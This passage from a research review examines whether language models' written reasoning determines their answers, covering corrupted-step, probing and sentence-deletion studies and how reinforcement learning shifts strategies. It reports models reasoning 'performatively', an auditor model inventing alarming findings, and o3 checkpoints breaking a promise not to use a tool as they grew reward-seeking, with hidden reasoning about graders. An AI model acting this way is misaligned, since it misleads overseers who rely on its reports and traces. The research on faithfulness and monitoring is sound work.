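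The 40.9 per cent figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Many of the answers are words or option letters, and the automatic scoring sometimes marked a right answer wrong. Two human annotators labelled a random sample of 60 Gemma continuations and found that the model had followed the error in 24 per cent of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44 per cent according to the automatic labels. They found 15 per cent on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks did not change.

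Errors also had more effect early in a trace. Across the three benchmarks, Gemma followed 33.5 per cent of the errors placed a quarter of the way through and 22.5 per cent of those placed three-quarters of the way through. An early error can affect more of the calculation, but the model may also have settled on its answer by the three-quarter point.

### Difficulty and the kind of error

On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed a number or an arithmetic operation, but on the other two benchmarks they inserted misleading text, such as a claim that a wrong option was clearly right. The low rate on GSM8K could therefore have come from the kind of error rather than the ease of the problems.

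To separate the two, they inserted misleading text into GSM8K solutions and changed numbers in a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. With the results they already had, this gave all four combinations for Gemma:

| Kind of error | GSM8K (easy) | Multistep arithmetic (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error misled Gemma more often on hard problems than on easy ones, by 61 percentage points for changed numbers and 12 for misleading text. The two kinds had similar rates on the easy problems, but the rate for changed numbers was 46 points higher on the hard ones. The size of the change mattered much less, since adding 1 to a number misled Gemma about as often as doubling it.

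Changed numbers were more harmful than misleading text on only some of the hard tasks. When evaluating logical expressions or counting objects, Gemma followed the numbers slightly less often than the text. Jia and Mu suggest that a changed number corrupts the computation only when the task is arithmetic, and that on other tasks the model can treat it as irrelevant.

They also fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of what the regression explained, and the kind of error for only 0.8 per cent. These shares depend on the make-up of the sample. Fewer than 2,000 of the continuations combined a changed number with a task other than GSM8K, and the hardest category in the regression contained changed numbers only. The table is a better guide, which shows that the effect of difficulty varies greatly with the kind of error.

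The clearest evidence that Gemma follows errors more often in harder subjects comes from comparisons within MMLU, because every question has four options and Jia and Mu used the same five kinds of misleading text throughout. Across 29 subjects, the rate at which Gemma followed errors ranged from 7.5 per cent in high-school psychology, where its ordinary accuracy was 93 per cent, to 53.7 per cent in global facts. In college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36 per cent, the rate was 52.2 per cent. The extremes are uncertain because some subjects have few cases (54 for global facts), but the trend holds across the whole list.

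Global facts ranks at the top even though its questions call for knowledge more than for long reasoning, which suggests that the gradient doesn't simply divide recall questions from reasoning questions. A likelier explanation is that Gemma followed the errors there because it had no confident memory of these facts to set against the misleading text.

Some of the inserted text also stated a wrong answer outright, and a model may adopt a stated answer without following any reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of worked GSM8K solutions. The accuracy of a small Qwen model fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by 4 points when that line was removed. Another test left the working correct and added a wrong final answer. Accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero in models with about 7 billion parameters, though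 a model with 32 billion followed the wrong answer only about 1 per cent of the time.

Jia and Mu's results show the same effect. On MMLU, Gemma followed 31 per cent of the insertions that confidently asserted a wrong answer but only 8.5 per cent of those that contradicted a factual premise. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 43.8 and 32.4 per cent. Stating an answer therefore raises the rate on both benchmarks, but it does not create the gap between the benchmarks, which is wider for contradicted premises.

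### How a model survives a corrupted step

A model that ignores an altered step may still have needed the other steps. Jia and Mu give the example of a solution in which someone with 5 apples buys 3 more. They change the 3 to a 7, and a model that bypasses the error continues with 8 apples. Adding 5 and 3 within a single pass lets the model bypass only that line, and the rest of a longer solution could still depend on what the model writes.

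Reasoning models often recover from disruptions to their reasoning by writing more. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They disrupted each model's own trace in seven ways, from paraphrasing it to inserting a false mathematical fact, and had the model resume eight times. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of the eight attempts. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" often accompanied the recovery, and irrelevant or false insertions could make the trace more than three times as long. A model that recovers this way is using a legible strategy, but a test that counted only right answers would make its reasoning seem to have no effect on the answer.

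A model might instead discard the corrupted trace and solve the problem from scratch when it gives its final answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by removing the question, so that models had only the corrupted reasoning to work from. Models, especially larger ones, still gave correct answers, so they must have recovered at least some of these from the trace.

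The difficulty gradient could also arise without any change in how much the written working contributes. In the earlier example of 25 + 75, recall added 4 to the score of the right answer and the working added 2 to the answer it supported, so the model would follow an altered line 12 per cent of the time. Suppose that on a hard question the working still adds 2 but recall adds only 1. The probability of following the error is then

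e² / (e² + e¹) = 73 per cent.

The model would follow six times as many errors on hard questions as on easy ones, even though it gave the written working the same weight on both. The difference would then reflect the strength of its memories, not a switch between procedures. The balance between memory and text would still depend on the input, so an average across questions would be misleading.

### Predicting the answer before the trace reaches it

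Boppana and colleagues studied reasoning without altering it. They tested two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At points throughout each reasoning trace, they used three methods to try to predict which of the four options the model would eventually choose.

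They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal activations. They also cut off the trace and forced the model to answer at once. In a third test, they gave the partial trace to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it which answer the reasoning was heading for, allowing it to reply that it was too early to tell.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were right far more often than chance from the beginning, but the reader needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Averaged over every position in R1's traces, the best probe identified the final answer 88 per cent of the time on MMLU-Redux and 68 per cent on GPQA-Diamond.

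To compare the benchmarks, Boppana and colleagues measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose over a trace and took the difference between the probe's rate and the reader's. A difference near zero means the answer became available inside the model about as fast as it emerged in the text. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so it fell by only about half on the hard questions.

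Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on MMLU questions, which could explain why it did worse on GPQA-Diamond. But the forced answers required no training and showed the same contrast, with differences for R1 of 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The size of the early gap is less certain, because they told the reader to withhold a prediction unless the text showed a clear preference, while the probe always had to choose an option and could be right by luck.

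Even when a probe can predict a model's answer early, the later text may still matter, because the model could start with a good guess and use the written reasoning to check it. On MMLU-Redux, however, most of the text added little to accuracy. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent, they saved 68 per cent of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. At the same threshold on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, they saved about a third of the tokens without losing accuracy.

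The researchers call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing as if undecided. Goodfire, where most of them work, stresses in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the word does not imply deception. Training rewards correct answers, so the model has no particular incentive to give an answer as soon as it has one.

Model size had a similar effect to question difficulty. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could predict the full R1's answers early in the trace. For a distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half, presumably because the smaller model had memorised fewer of the answers. Size made little difference between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

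### When a harder task does not mean a closer match

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, complicates the link between a problem's difficulty and whether the text states an answer when the model reaches it. The study examined nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. It checked at each step whether the model's activations already favoured the correct answer and whether the text had stated it. The two measures agreed on 62 per cent of steps.

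Agreement varied widely with the benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 91 per cent on logic problems about invented categories and 28 per cent on a planning task called ProsQA. The researchers found no reliable overall difference between their four main models, but the models differed greatly on some benchmarks. On a harder version of MMLU, agreement ranged from 13 per cent in one model to 92 per cent in another. Knowing the task is therefore little help in predicting the timing unless the model is also known.

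Agreement also tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, who found the closest match on questions that needed the reasoning. But much of the correlation comes from ProsQA. The measure also counts a step as agreement when neither the activations nor the text has reached the correct answer, so a model can have a high agreement score on a question it gets wrong.

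The two findings can also both be true. A model may need its first five written steps to find the answer, then write five more before stating it. The answer would depend on the first five steps, but it would already be available internally while the model wrote the last five.

Even when a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, that text may not show what the answer depends on. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how far a model's steps and answers depended on earlier text that did not logically support them. On mathematics and questions that combine several facts, they found more of this hidden dependence when the model was less certain of its answer. On difficult questions, the answer could therefore depend more on the trace without the trace becoming more faithful.

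### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty wanted a test that would work on commercial models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. They asked 16 models to think step by step on up to six tasks and split the replies into sentences. They then deleted one sentence at a time, showed the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked for an answer. They call the share of deletions that changed the answer "necessity". They also tested sufficiency by giving the model the question with only one sentence of its reasoning.

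Most general-purpose models had low necessity. Deletions changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1 per cent of the time when it judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and 9 per cent of the time on GSM8K. Claude Opus's necessity was at most 15 per cent on all six tasks. Kimi-K2.5's necessity varied more. It was 1 per cent on GSM8K and 39 per cent when the model sorted news stories by topic, though a summary table in the same paper gives 63 per cent for the news stories.

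Kimi's figures partly fit the difficulty gradient, since its accuracy was 67 per cent on the news stories and 96 per cent on GSM8K. But they do not show that it recalled the answers to the mathematics problems. Suppose a solution contains the lines "12 boxes of 4 make 48 pens", "48 minus 6 leaves 42" and "The answer is 42". Each line's result also appears in another line, so deleting any one line leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model needed to write all three to find it.

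Repetition has the same effect in other tasks. For a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences that all supported a negative verdict, so deleting any one of them left four. The review itself was also in the model's input.

Basu and Chakraborty reply that redundancy cannot explain such low scores. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, necessity can be at most 1/k, so a necessity of 0.1 per cent would require at least 1,000 routes. But that bound implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two complete routes are enough to bring necessity to zero, because deleting a sentence from one leaves the other intact.

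They partly allow for this problem by comparing accuracy with and without written reasoning. Kimi's accuracy in mathematics was 96 per cent with reasoning and 2 per cent without, so they classify its mathematics as "scaffolding", meaning that the reasoning helps but no particular sentence matters. But Kimi also scored only 3 per cent on film reviews when asked for a direct answer, although guessing would score about 50. The scoring program probably failed to find an answer in most of its replies.

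Asking for a direct answer may also fail to prevent reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told models to give only the final answer, then compared the results with answers they had cut off after a few words. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 percentage points from step-by-step prompting when the baseline was the instructed answers, and 16.0 when it was the cut-off answers, because the model had often written out its working despite the instruction. A model whose reasoning appears not to help may therefore be reasoning both with and without the step-by-step prompt.

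### Conflicting cues

To test which properties of an input make the steps matter, Basu and Chakraborty wrote 100 artificial questions of each of four types. Two types were reviews, with either a single cue, such as one negative word, or conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. The other two asked the model to classify something by three features or to do a short chain of arithmetic. The table shows the percentage of deletions that changed the answer.

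| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cue | 8 | 3 | 18 | 100 |
| Conflicting cues | 28 | 35 | 30 | 99 |
| Three features | 7 | 11 | 35 | 66 |
| Chain of arithmetic | 18 | 7 | 43 | 98 |

The paper concludes that conflicting cues, rather than long chains, make models use their reasoning. The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus fit this conclusion. Those for GPT-OSS-120B do not, because the necessity of its reasoning was higher on the three-feature questions and highest on arithmetic. MiniMax-M2.5 had high figures on every task, even for reviews with a single obvious cue.

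The comparison between single and conflicting cues is still useful because the task stays the same and only the input changes. In DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS-120B, conflict raised necessity by 12 to 32 percentage points. As with corrupted steps, though, the model may have given its written sentences the same weight in both cases. Removing a sentence about one cue can change the verdict when the two cues nearly balance, but not when everything in the review points the same way.

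### The exception that may be a measurement error

OpenAI's o4-mini appears to be a counterexample to the idea that models use their written steps only on some tasks. Its necessity was between 74 and 88 per cent on five of the six tasks, including simple film reviews, but 24 per cent on the sixth, a set of medical questions.

The sufficiency test makes these figures hard to believe. On film reviews, o4-mini recovered its original answer only 1.6 per cent of the time when given one sentence of its reasoning, even though the prompt also contained the review. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have matched about half the time. More likely, many of the replies were empty or in a form the scoring program could not read. If this also happened after deletions, the program would have counted those failures as changed answers and inflated the measured necessity.

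The scoring had already caused a similar error elsewhere. An early version of the program looked for topic names in the wrong order and gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73 per cent on news stories. The figure fell to 3.5 per cent after Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program. They did not report a similar correction for o4-mini.

The test also could not cover the most important part of o4-mini's reasoning, because OpenAI keeps the model's full reasoning hidden. Basu and Chakraborty deleted sentences from the visible reply, which the model writes after it has finished thinking, and the model could reason in private again each time they showed it the edited reply. Even an accurate necessity score would therefore measure how the model uses a written explanation, and a developer monitoring the hidden reasoning could not assume that the score applied there. The same objection applies to other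 commercial models that reason in private before they reply.

### Why the studies disagree about reasoning training

Jia and Mu found that a reasoning-trained model followed fewer corrupted steps than ordinary models did. Basu and Chakraborty found that deleting steps changed the answers of reasoning-trained models much more often than those of ordinary models. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes written steps matter, but Jia and Mu's results could suggest the opposite.

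Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. An altered number contradicts something in the question or in an earlier line, so a model that checks its work can notice and correct it, whereas deleting a sentence leaves nothing false to notice. A model that reads its working carefully could therefore resist corruption and still be sensitive to deletion. Von Recum and colleagues' results support the first half of this explanation, since the reasoning models they tested recovered from false steps by expressing doubt and working further.

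Jia and Mu also altered a different part of the reasoning in their reasoning-trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The model writes a long thinking section and then a shorter solution, and they altered only steps in the solution. The model has usually worked out its answer by then, so the low error rates are weak evidence of how much it depends on the thinking section.

Neither study isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The R1 models used in both are Qwen and Llama models distilled from the full DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. This could matter, since Wang and colleagues found distilled models easier to sway than models trained with reinforcement learning. Basu and Chakraborty also classed Grok-4's reasoning mode as trained without reinforcement learning, although its developer, xAI, had not disclosed how it trained the model. They inferred this from the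 model's low scores, so Grok-4 cannot count as evidence that models without such training score low.

Comparing models with the same base shows smaller differences. Li, Yang and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 with R1 distillations of the same size. In the distilled models, agreement between the text and the internal answer was almost the same at 7 billion parameters, 6 percentage points higher at 14 billion and 11 points lower at 32 billion, mostly because of one benchmark. Basu and Chakraborty themselves cite a study by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. The effect of such training probably depends on what the developer rewards and which kind of dependence the researcher measures.

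### Differences between tasks and between questions

Most of these results compare groups of questions. Gemma's rate of 22.3 per cent on MMLU is an average, which could come from questions with similar rates or from a mixture of high and low ones. The variation across subjects rules out a uniform rate across MMLU, but the same uncertainty remains within each subject.

Jia and Mu report what share of the variation explained by their regression was due to difficulty. Their rates and sample sizes also make it possible to estimate how much variation the regression explained in total. It explained about 11 per cent, measured by deviance, a standard measure of how badly a model fits yes-or-no outcomes. Their four levels of difficulty are therefore of fairly little help in predicting whether a particular error will carry through. Because they had Gemma always choose its most likely next token, chance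 in sampling cannot account for the remaining variation. It must come from differences between questions at the same level, or between the steps and errors the researchers chose.

Boppana and colleagues found large differences between traces on a single benchmark. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, or 41 per cent, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. The same was true of 24 per cent of GPT-OSS's traces.

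Two of R1's traces show the contrast. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe predicted the same answer with high confidence throughout. When asked what Python 3 would print for an instruction in Python 2 style, R1 first favoured the answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 it noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. A monitor reading the traces would have learned when R1 changed its mind in the second, but not when it settled on an answer in the first, although both questions come from the same benchmark, the one with the larger average mismatch.

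Ariel and colleagues told 29 open-weight models to give only the answer and recorded which questions got long replies, many of which contained reasoning. They estimated each question's difficulty for a model from how often the other models got it wrong without room to reason. Within a given model, each additional 10 points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a long reply by 1.11, both on GSM8K and on a benchmark of competition mathematics.

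That effect is consistent but modest. A model that wrote long replies to 40 per cent of questions at one level of difficulty would write them to about 53 per cent of questions 50 points harder. In a few models the effect ran the other way. A long reply shows that the model wrote out some working, but its answer may not have depended on that working.

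## How the mix of strategies changes during training

The strategy a model uses on a question can change during training even if its answer stays the same. Testing a finished model shows only the final mix of strategies. Siegler and Jenkins used the microgenetic method to address the same problem in studying children.

### A microgenetic study of a model

During training, developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints. A microgenetic study of a model would give the same questions to many closely spaced checkpoints and classify the strategy behind each answer. Suppose a model always gets 25 + 75 right. At one checkpoint, changing the carried 1 in its working changes the answer in nine attempts out of ten, but at a later checkpoint it does so in only one out of ten. Testing only the finished model would show that it mostly ignores the carried digit. Testing the series of checkpoints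 would also show that the model once depended on the digit, when it stopped doing so, and whether its written working changed at the same time.

Models are easier than children to study in this way. Testing a checkpoint doesn't change it, so researchers can give it the same sum a thousand times. They can also go back to an earlier checkpoint, or copy part of a later one into it. But they still need a way to classify the strategy behind each answer without relying on the model's own explanation.

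Rosu and Wang (2026) used a similar design in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours, had a small model summarise the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, and sorted the summaries into 14 types, which let them plot how the mix changed over training. However, the summaries describe only what the transcripts contain, and a transcript can misrepresent the work behind it. Under two of the reward schemes they tried first, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

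### Counting that fades as recall improves

In *A Small Math Model*, Rahman and Shrager (2025) rebuilt Siegler and Shrager's original choice model as a neural network and followed it through 50,000 training cycles as it learned to add numbers from 1 to 5. The network can recall an answer or count on simulated fingers, and it learns to count while it learns to add.

For each sum, the network gives every possible answer a probability. Its confidence is higher when the entropy of these probabilities is lower, which happens when one answer has nearly all of the probability. For 3 + 4, the entropy is 2 bits if four answers are equally likely, but 0.24 bits if 7 has a probability of 97 per cent and three other answers have 1 per cent each. When confidence is below a threshold, the network counts instead of recalling an answer, and training then teaches it to recall the answer it reached by counting.

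Early in training, the network tended to answer 3 + 4 with 3 or 4, which repeat a number in the question, or with 5, which continues the count. It also miscounted and learned answers close to 7. Finger-counting became more common until accuracy began to rise quickly. Finger-counting then declined to zero, with a few brief recoveries, as recall became almost perfect. When Rahman and Shrager introduced addition before the network could count well, its counting errors held it back at first, but further training corrected them.

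The experiment shows that a network trained by standard methods can produce the rise and fall described by Siegler's overlapping waves theory. But Rahman and Shrager supplied both strategies, counting and recall, and the rule for switching between them. Under that rule, counting has to disappear once confidence in recall is high enough, so its disappearance is weak evidence that a language model would abandon its written steps in the same way.

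### Recall inside a written procedure

In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) taught a model only a written procedure and looked for signs that it developed recall by itself. They trained the 86-million-parameter model from scratch on 90,000 worked problems in Indonesian, with no reward for correct answers. The solutions followed GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that calculates from left to right. For 367 + 485, the method first adds 3 and 4 to get 7 in the hundreds place. Since 6 and 8 make 14, it raises the 7 to 8 and writes 4. Since 7 and 5 make 12, it raises the 4 to 5 and writes 2, which gives 852.

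At several checkpoints, the researchers blocked the model's access to an earlier part of its working and measured how much worse it predicted a later part. Blocking a part that the procedure needed worsened its predictions more than blocking an irrelevant one, even before accuracy rose much. The model was already following the procedure but got many of the procedure's small sums wrong. Between about 3,000 and 12,500 training steps, these errors became rarer and accuracy on whole problems rose from under 10 per cent to about 60 per cent, eventually passing 80 per cent.

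Lumbantobing and Situngkir conclude that the model had learned to recall the small sums, as people do in mental arithmetic. Their main evidence is that a probe could identify the correct digit more and more easily from the final layers just before the model wrote it. But any model that writes the right digit must have it available by then, whether it recalled it or computed it within the forward pass.

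If the model did recall the small sums, recall made its written procedure more accurate but did not replace it. Every training example included the written steps, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would drop them if training allowed it.

### Strategies that share parts and compete

In an experiment in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), one strategy replaces another during training. The researchers showed a two-layer transformer two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character of the same kind as one of the first two, and trained it to give the third character's label. Suppose the character X always has the label 24 and Y always has 25. Given X–24, Y–25 and another X, the network can find the earlier X and copy the label beside it, which is a form of in-context learning.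 Or it can learn over many sequences that X goes with 24, and select 24 from the two labels shown. This second strategy is a hybrid because it relies on a memorized pairing but fails if the right label is missing from the sequence.

Both strategies give the right answer on ordinary sequences, so the researchers tested checkpoints with the labels swapped. When shown X–25, Y–24 and another X, a network using the copying strategy answers 25, and one using the hybrid strategy answers 24. Copying dominated early in training. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences as the balance shifted toward the hybrid, which then became dominant.

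The strategies shared much of the network. Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training. This hardly changed the behaviour of checkpoints from after the initial stage of learning, so the switch between strategies had taken place in the first layer.

This sharing also helped copying appear. When labels changed from one sequence to the next, so that only copying could work, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly if the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training. Second layers from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into its training. Singh and colleagues call this combination of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

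They reproduced the pattern with a small mathematical model. In simplified form, training reduces the quantity

loss = (C + μ) × H + α × B,

where C is the error of copying, H is the error of the hybrid, and B is large only when the network has the parts specific to both. Suppose copying becomes perfect first, so C = 0. If μ is 0.1, the loss still includes 0.1 × H, so training continues to improve the hybrid, and the last term then pushes copying out. If μ is zero, perfect copying leaves nothing for the hybrid to improve.

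Under the model, copying should last if it works as well as the hybrid. Singh and colleagues tested this by making the matching character in the sequence identical to the third one. Previously, it had been a different drawing of the same character. Copying then persisted in both the small network and one with twelve layers. The experiment shows that a model can change strategy while still answering correctly, but because these networks write no reasoning, it cannot show how a chain of thought competes with recall.

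### What a reward for correct answers strengthens

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model for a correct answer, however the model reached it. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

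Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times. In three attempts it works out the right answer, in three it recalls the answer and adds plausible working, and in two it gets the answer wrong. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt has an advantage of 0.58. If the three attempts at recall had failed, the three reasoned attempts would each have had an advantage of 1.29. Wang and colleagues argue that recall therefore weakens the training signal for reasoning, as well as being reinforced itself.

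Equal rewards don't keep the two strategies in the same proportion. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of GRPO training changes the log-weight of a behaviour, θ, by

Δθ = κη × π × Ā,

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage and κη is a constant for the training method. Suppose 60 per cent of attempts reason correctly, 30 per cent recall correctly and 10 per cent are wrong. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.33. If the constant is 1, reasoning gains 0.2 and recall 0.1, so the ratio of reasoning to recall rises from 2 to about 2.2. Had recall started with the larger share, it would have gained on reasoning instead. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer" for this kind of dynamic.

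Across 318 training runs, the Beam researchers predicted the effects of reinforcement learning more accurately with an equation that combined a behaviour's starting share and its reward advantage than with the starting share alone. They studied behaviours relevant to safety and alignment, so it is uncertain how well the equation would predict competition between recall and written reasoning, especially if the two share parts of the network.

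Reward can also strengthen features that merely accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. The experimenters trained a model on GSM8K word problems for 20 updates and tracked features of its internal activity. A feature's correlation with reward at the start was associated with whether it became more or less common, although the size of the change varied. Neatly written reasoning could spread in the same way if it tends to accompany correct answers, even when the model has recalled those answers rather than worked them out.

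### Suppressing recall during training

Wang and colleagues added a step to GRPO that makes the model less likely to produce memorised answers, so that training would not reward recall. They call the method forgetting-augmented reinforcement learning (FARL). They trained R1-Llama-8B on 1,353 mathematics and logic questions, then tested it with planted memories and misleading cues that pointed to different wrong answers. The table gives percentages.

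| Training | Followed the cue | Gave the planted answer | Accuracy in mathematics and logic | Accuracy in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.8 | 38.1 | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| Correct answers without reasoning | 39.2 | 31.1 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| GRPO | 25.9 | 26.2 | 86.9 | 74.5 |
| FARL | 19.7 | 23.4 | 89.1 | 75.7 |

Wang and colleagues report that FARL improved accuracy relative to the original model by 22.8 per cent in mathematics and logic and 5.8 per cent in other subjects. Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of these gains. FARL added 2.2 percentage points to GRPO's accuracy in mathematics and logic and 1.2 points in other subjects.

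GRPO also made the model less likely to give the planted answer, even though it rewards recall whenever recall is right, so rewarding a shortcut doesn't guarantee that the model will use it more. But the lower rate of following cues is ambiguous here too, because the model may have been ignoring its trace. The GRPO results could therefore be compatible with the drop in faithfulness that Han and colleagues found after training on correctness alone.

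### Learning what the grader rewards

A model may also earn reward by working out what its grader rewards. This produces the same behaviour as following the developer's intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between the two strategies at four stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training.

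Researchers trained two copies of a checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task. When the copies came from an early checkpoint, the one trained on documents in which the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the other copy. At a late checkpoint, the rates were 87 and 9 per cent.

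Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint much more honest, probably because they drew attention to promises. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative than either copy's honesty rate, and it widened from 16 to 78 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's supposed preference had more influence later in training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed little. The increase was clear on short programming problems and the promise task, but results were mixed on two other sets they examined in detail. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs.

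The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not reproduce the effect in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

Models do not always write down their reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this unwritten reasoning increased as Claude Fable 5 was trained, and that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered the model's reward. The German second-grade students soon began to report their shortcut, but training that rewards only results does not push a model to report its shortcuts.

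Researchers are now trying to predict which strategies will spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate, even if it is rare at first. One reason to expect this, according to Højmark and colleagues, is that attending to the grader is rewarded in many different tasks. By the same logic, varied training should favour recall less, since a memorised answer helps with only one question.

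### Where the comparison with children fails

In both reinforcement learning and Siegler's choice model, success makes a strategy more likely to be used again, and no separate process has to compare the options. Siegler's model also takes speed into account, so a child has a reason to prefer recall to counting when both are accurate. In reinforcement learning, a reward for correctness alone doesn't favour the faster of two accurate strategies. Penalising long reasoning traces would make training more like Siegler's model in this respect.

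The choice model also learns from every correct count, even on a problem it always gets right. GRPO instead compares attempts at the same problem with one another, so if all eight attempts at 25 + 75 are right, each has an advantage of zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward signal. The strategy that a GRPO-trained model uses on easy sums may still change as a side effect of training on problems it sometimes gets wrong.

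Siegler's simulation gradually learns to recall an answer by counting to it correctly. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce a successful reasoning trace and the answer that follows it, but this need not teach the model to give the answer without the trace.

Siegler's simulation has a built-in rule that makes it try again when recall is too weak, but a language model has to learn when to change strategy. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this with an artificial task in which a model could switch to a hammer after its default tool failed. When 1 in 23 decisions in the original training text showed the switch, the model learned to make it in nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts. When examples were too rare, reinforcement learning made the model rely more on its default tool and left it worse off than before.

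In the successful runs, the model learned a general skill. In one run, its probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points in a situation where it had never tried the hammer during reinforcement learning. Training on one problem can therefore change the strategy a model uses on another.

### A result for one checkpoint

A measurement of faithfulness applies to the checkpoint that the researchers tested. If a developer finds that a model's answers depend on its reasoning traces in 80 per cent of cases and then trains the model further, the figure may no longer be right, even if accuracy and the style of the traces stay the same. The developer would have to repeat the test on the version it releases, using the same questions so that a different sample could not explain a change in the figure.

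Developers who read traces during training, for instance to catch a model cheating on its tasks, need to test more often. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, tests at 3 million and 20 million sequences would have found two different dominant strategies, but not when one overtook the other. The safe interval between tests depends on how fast the mix is changing, which a developer cannot know from accuracy alone.

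## How to tell which strategy produced an answer

Researchers have to classify answers one at a time to tell which strategy produced each one. Siegler and Stern did this with German second graders by combining solution time as a measure of effort, the child's own report, and control problems on which the shortcut could not work.

All three have counterparts for language models. A model's solution time reveals little about its strategy, so researchers measure effort by how much of its trace the model needs before it can give its final answer. They also read the trace to see whether it mentions a shortcut. As a control, they give the model the same question with the shortcut removed, or changed so that it leads to a wrong answer.

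### Early or late, stated or unstated

Suppose a prompt is headed "Problem 265" and reads, "A hall has 14 rows of 23 seats, and people occupy 57 of them. How many seats are free?" The answer is 265. A model could multiply and subtract, or it could copy the problem number because it learned in training that this is always the answer. Combining the measures of effort and of what the model reports gives four kinds of trace.

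| | Trace states a shortcut | Trace states no shortcut |
|---|---|---|
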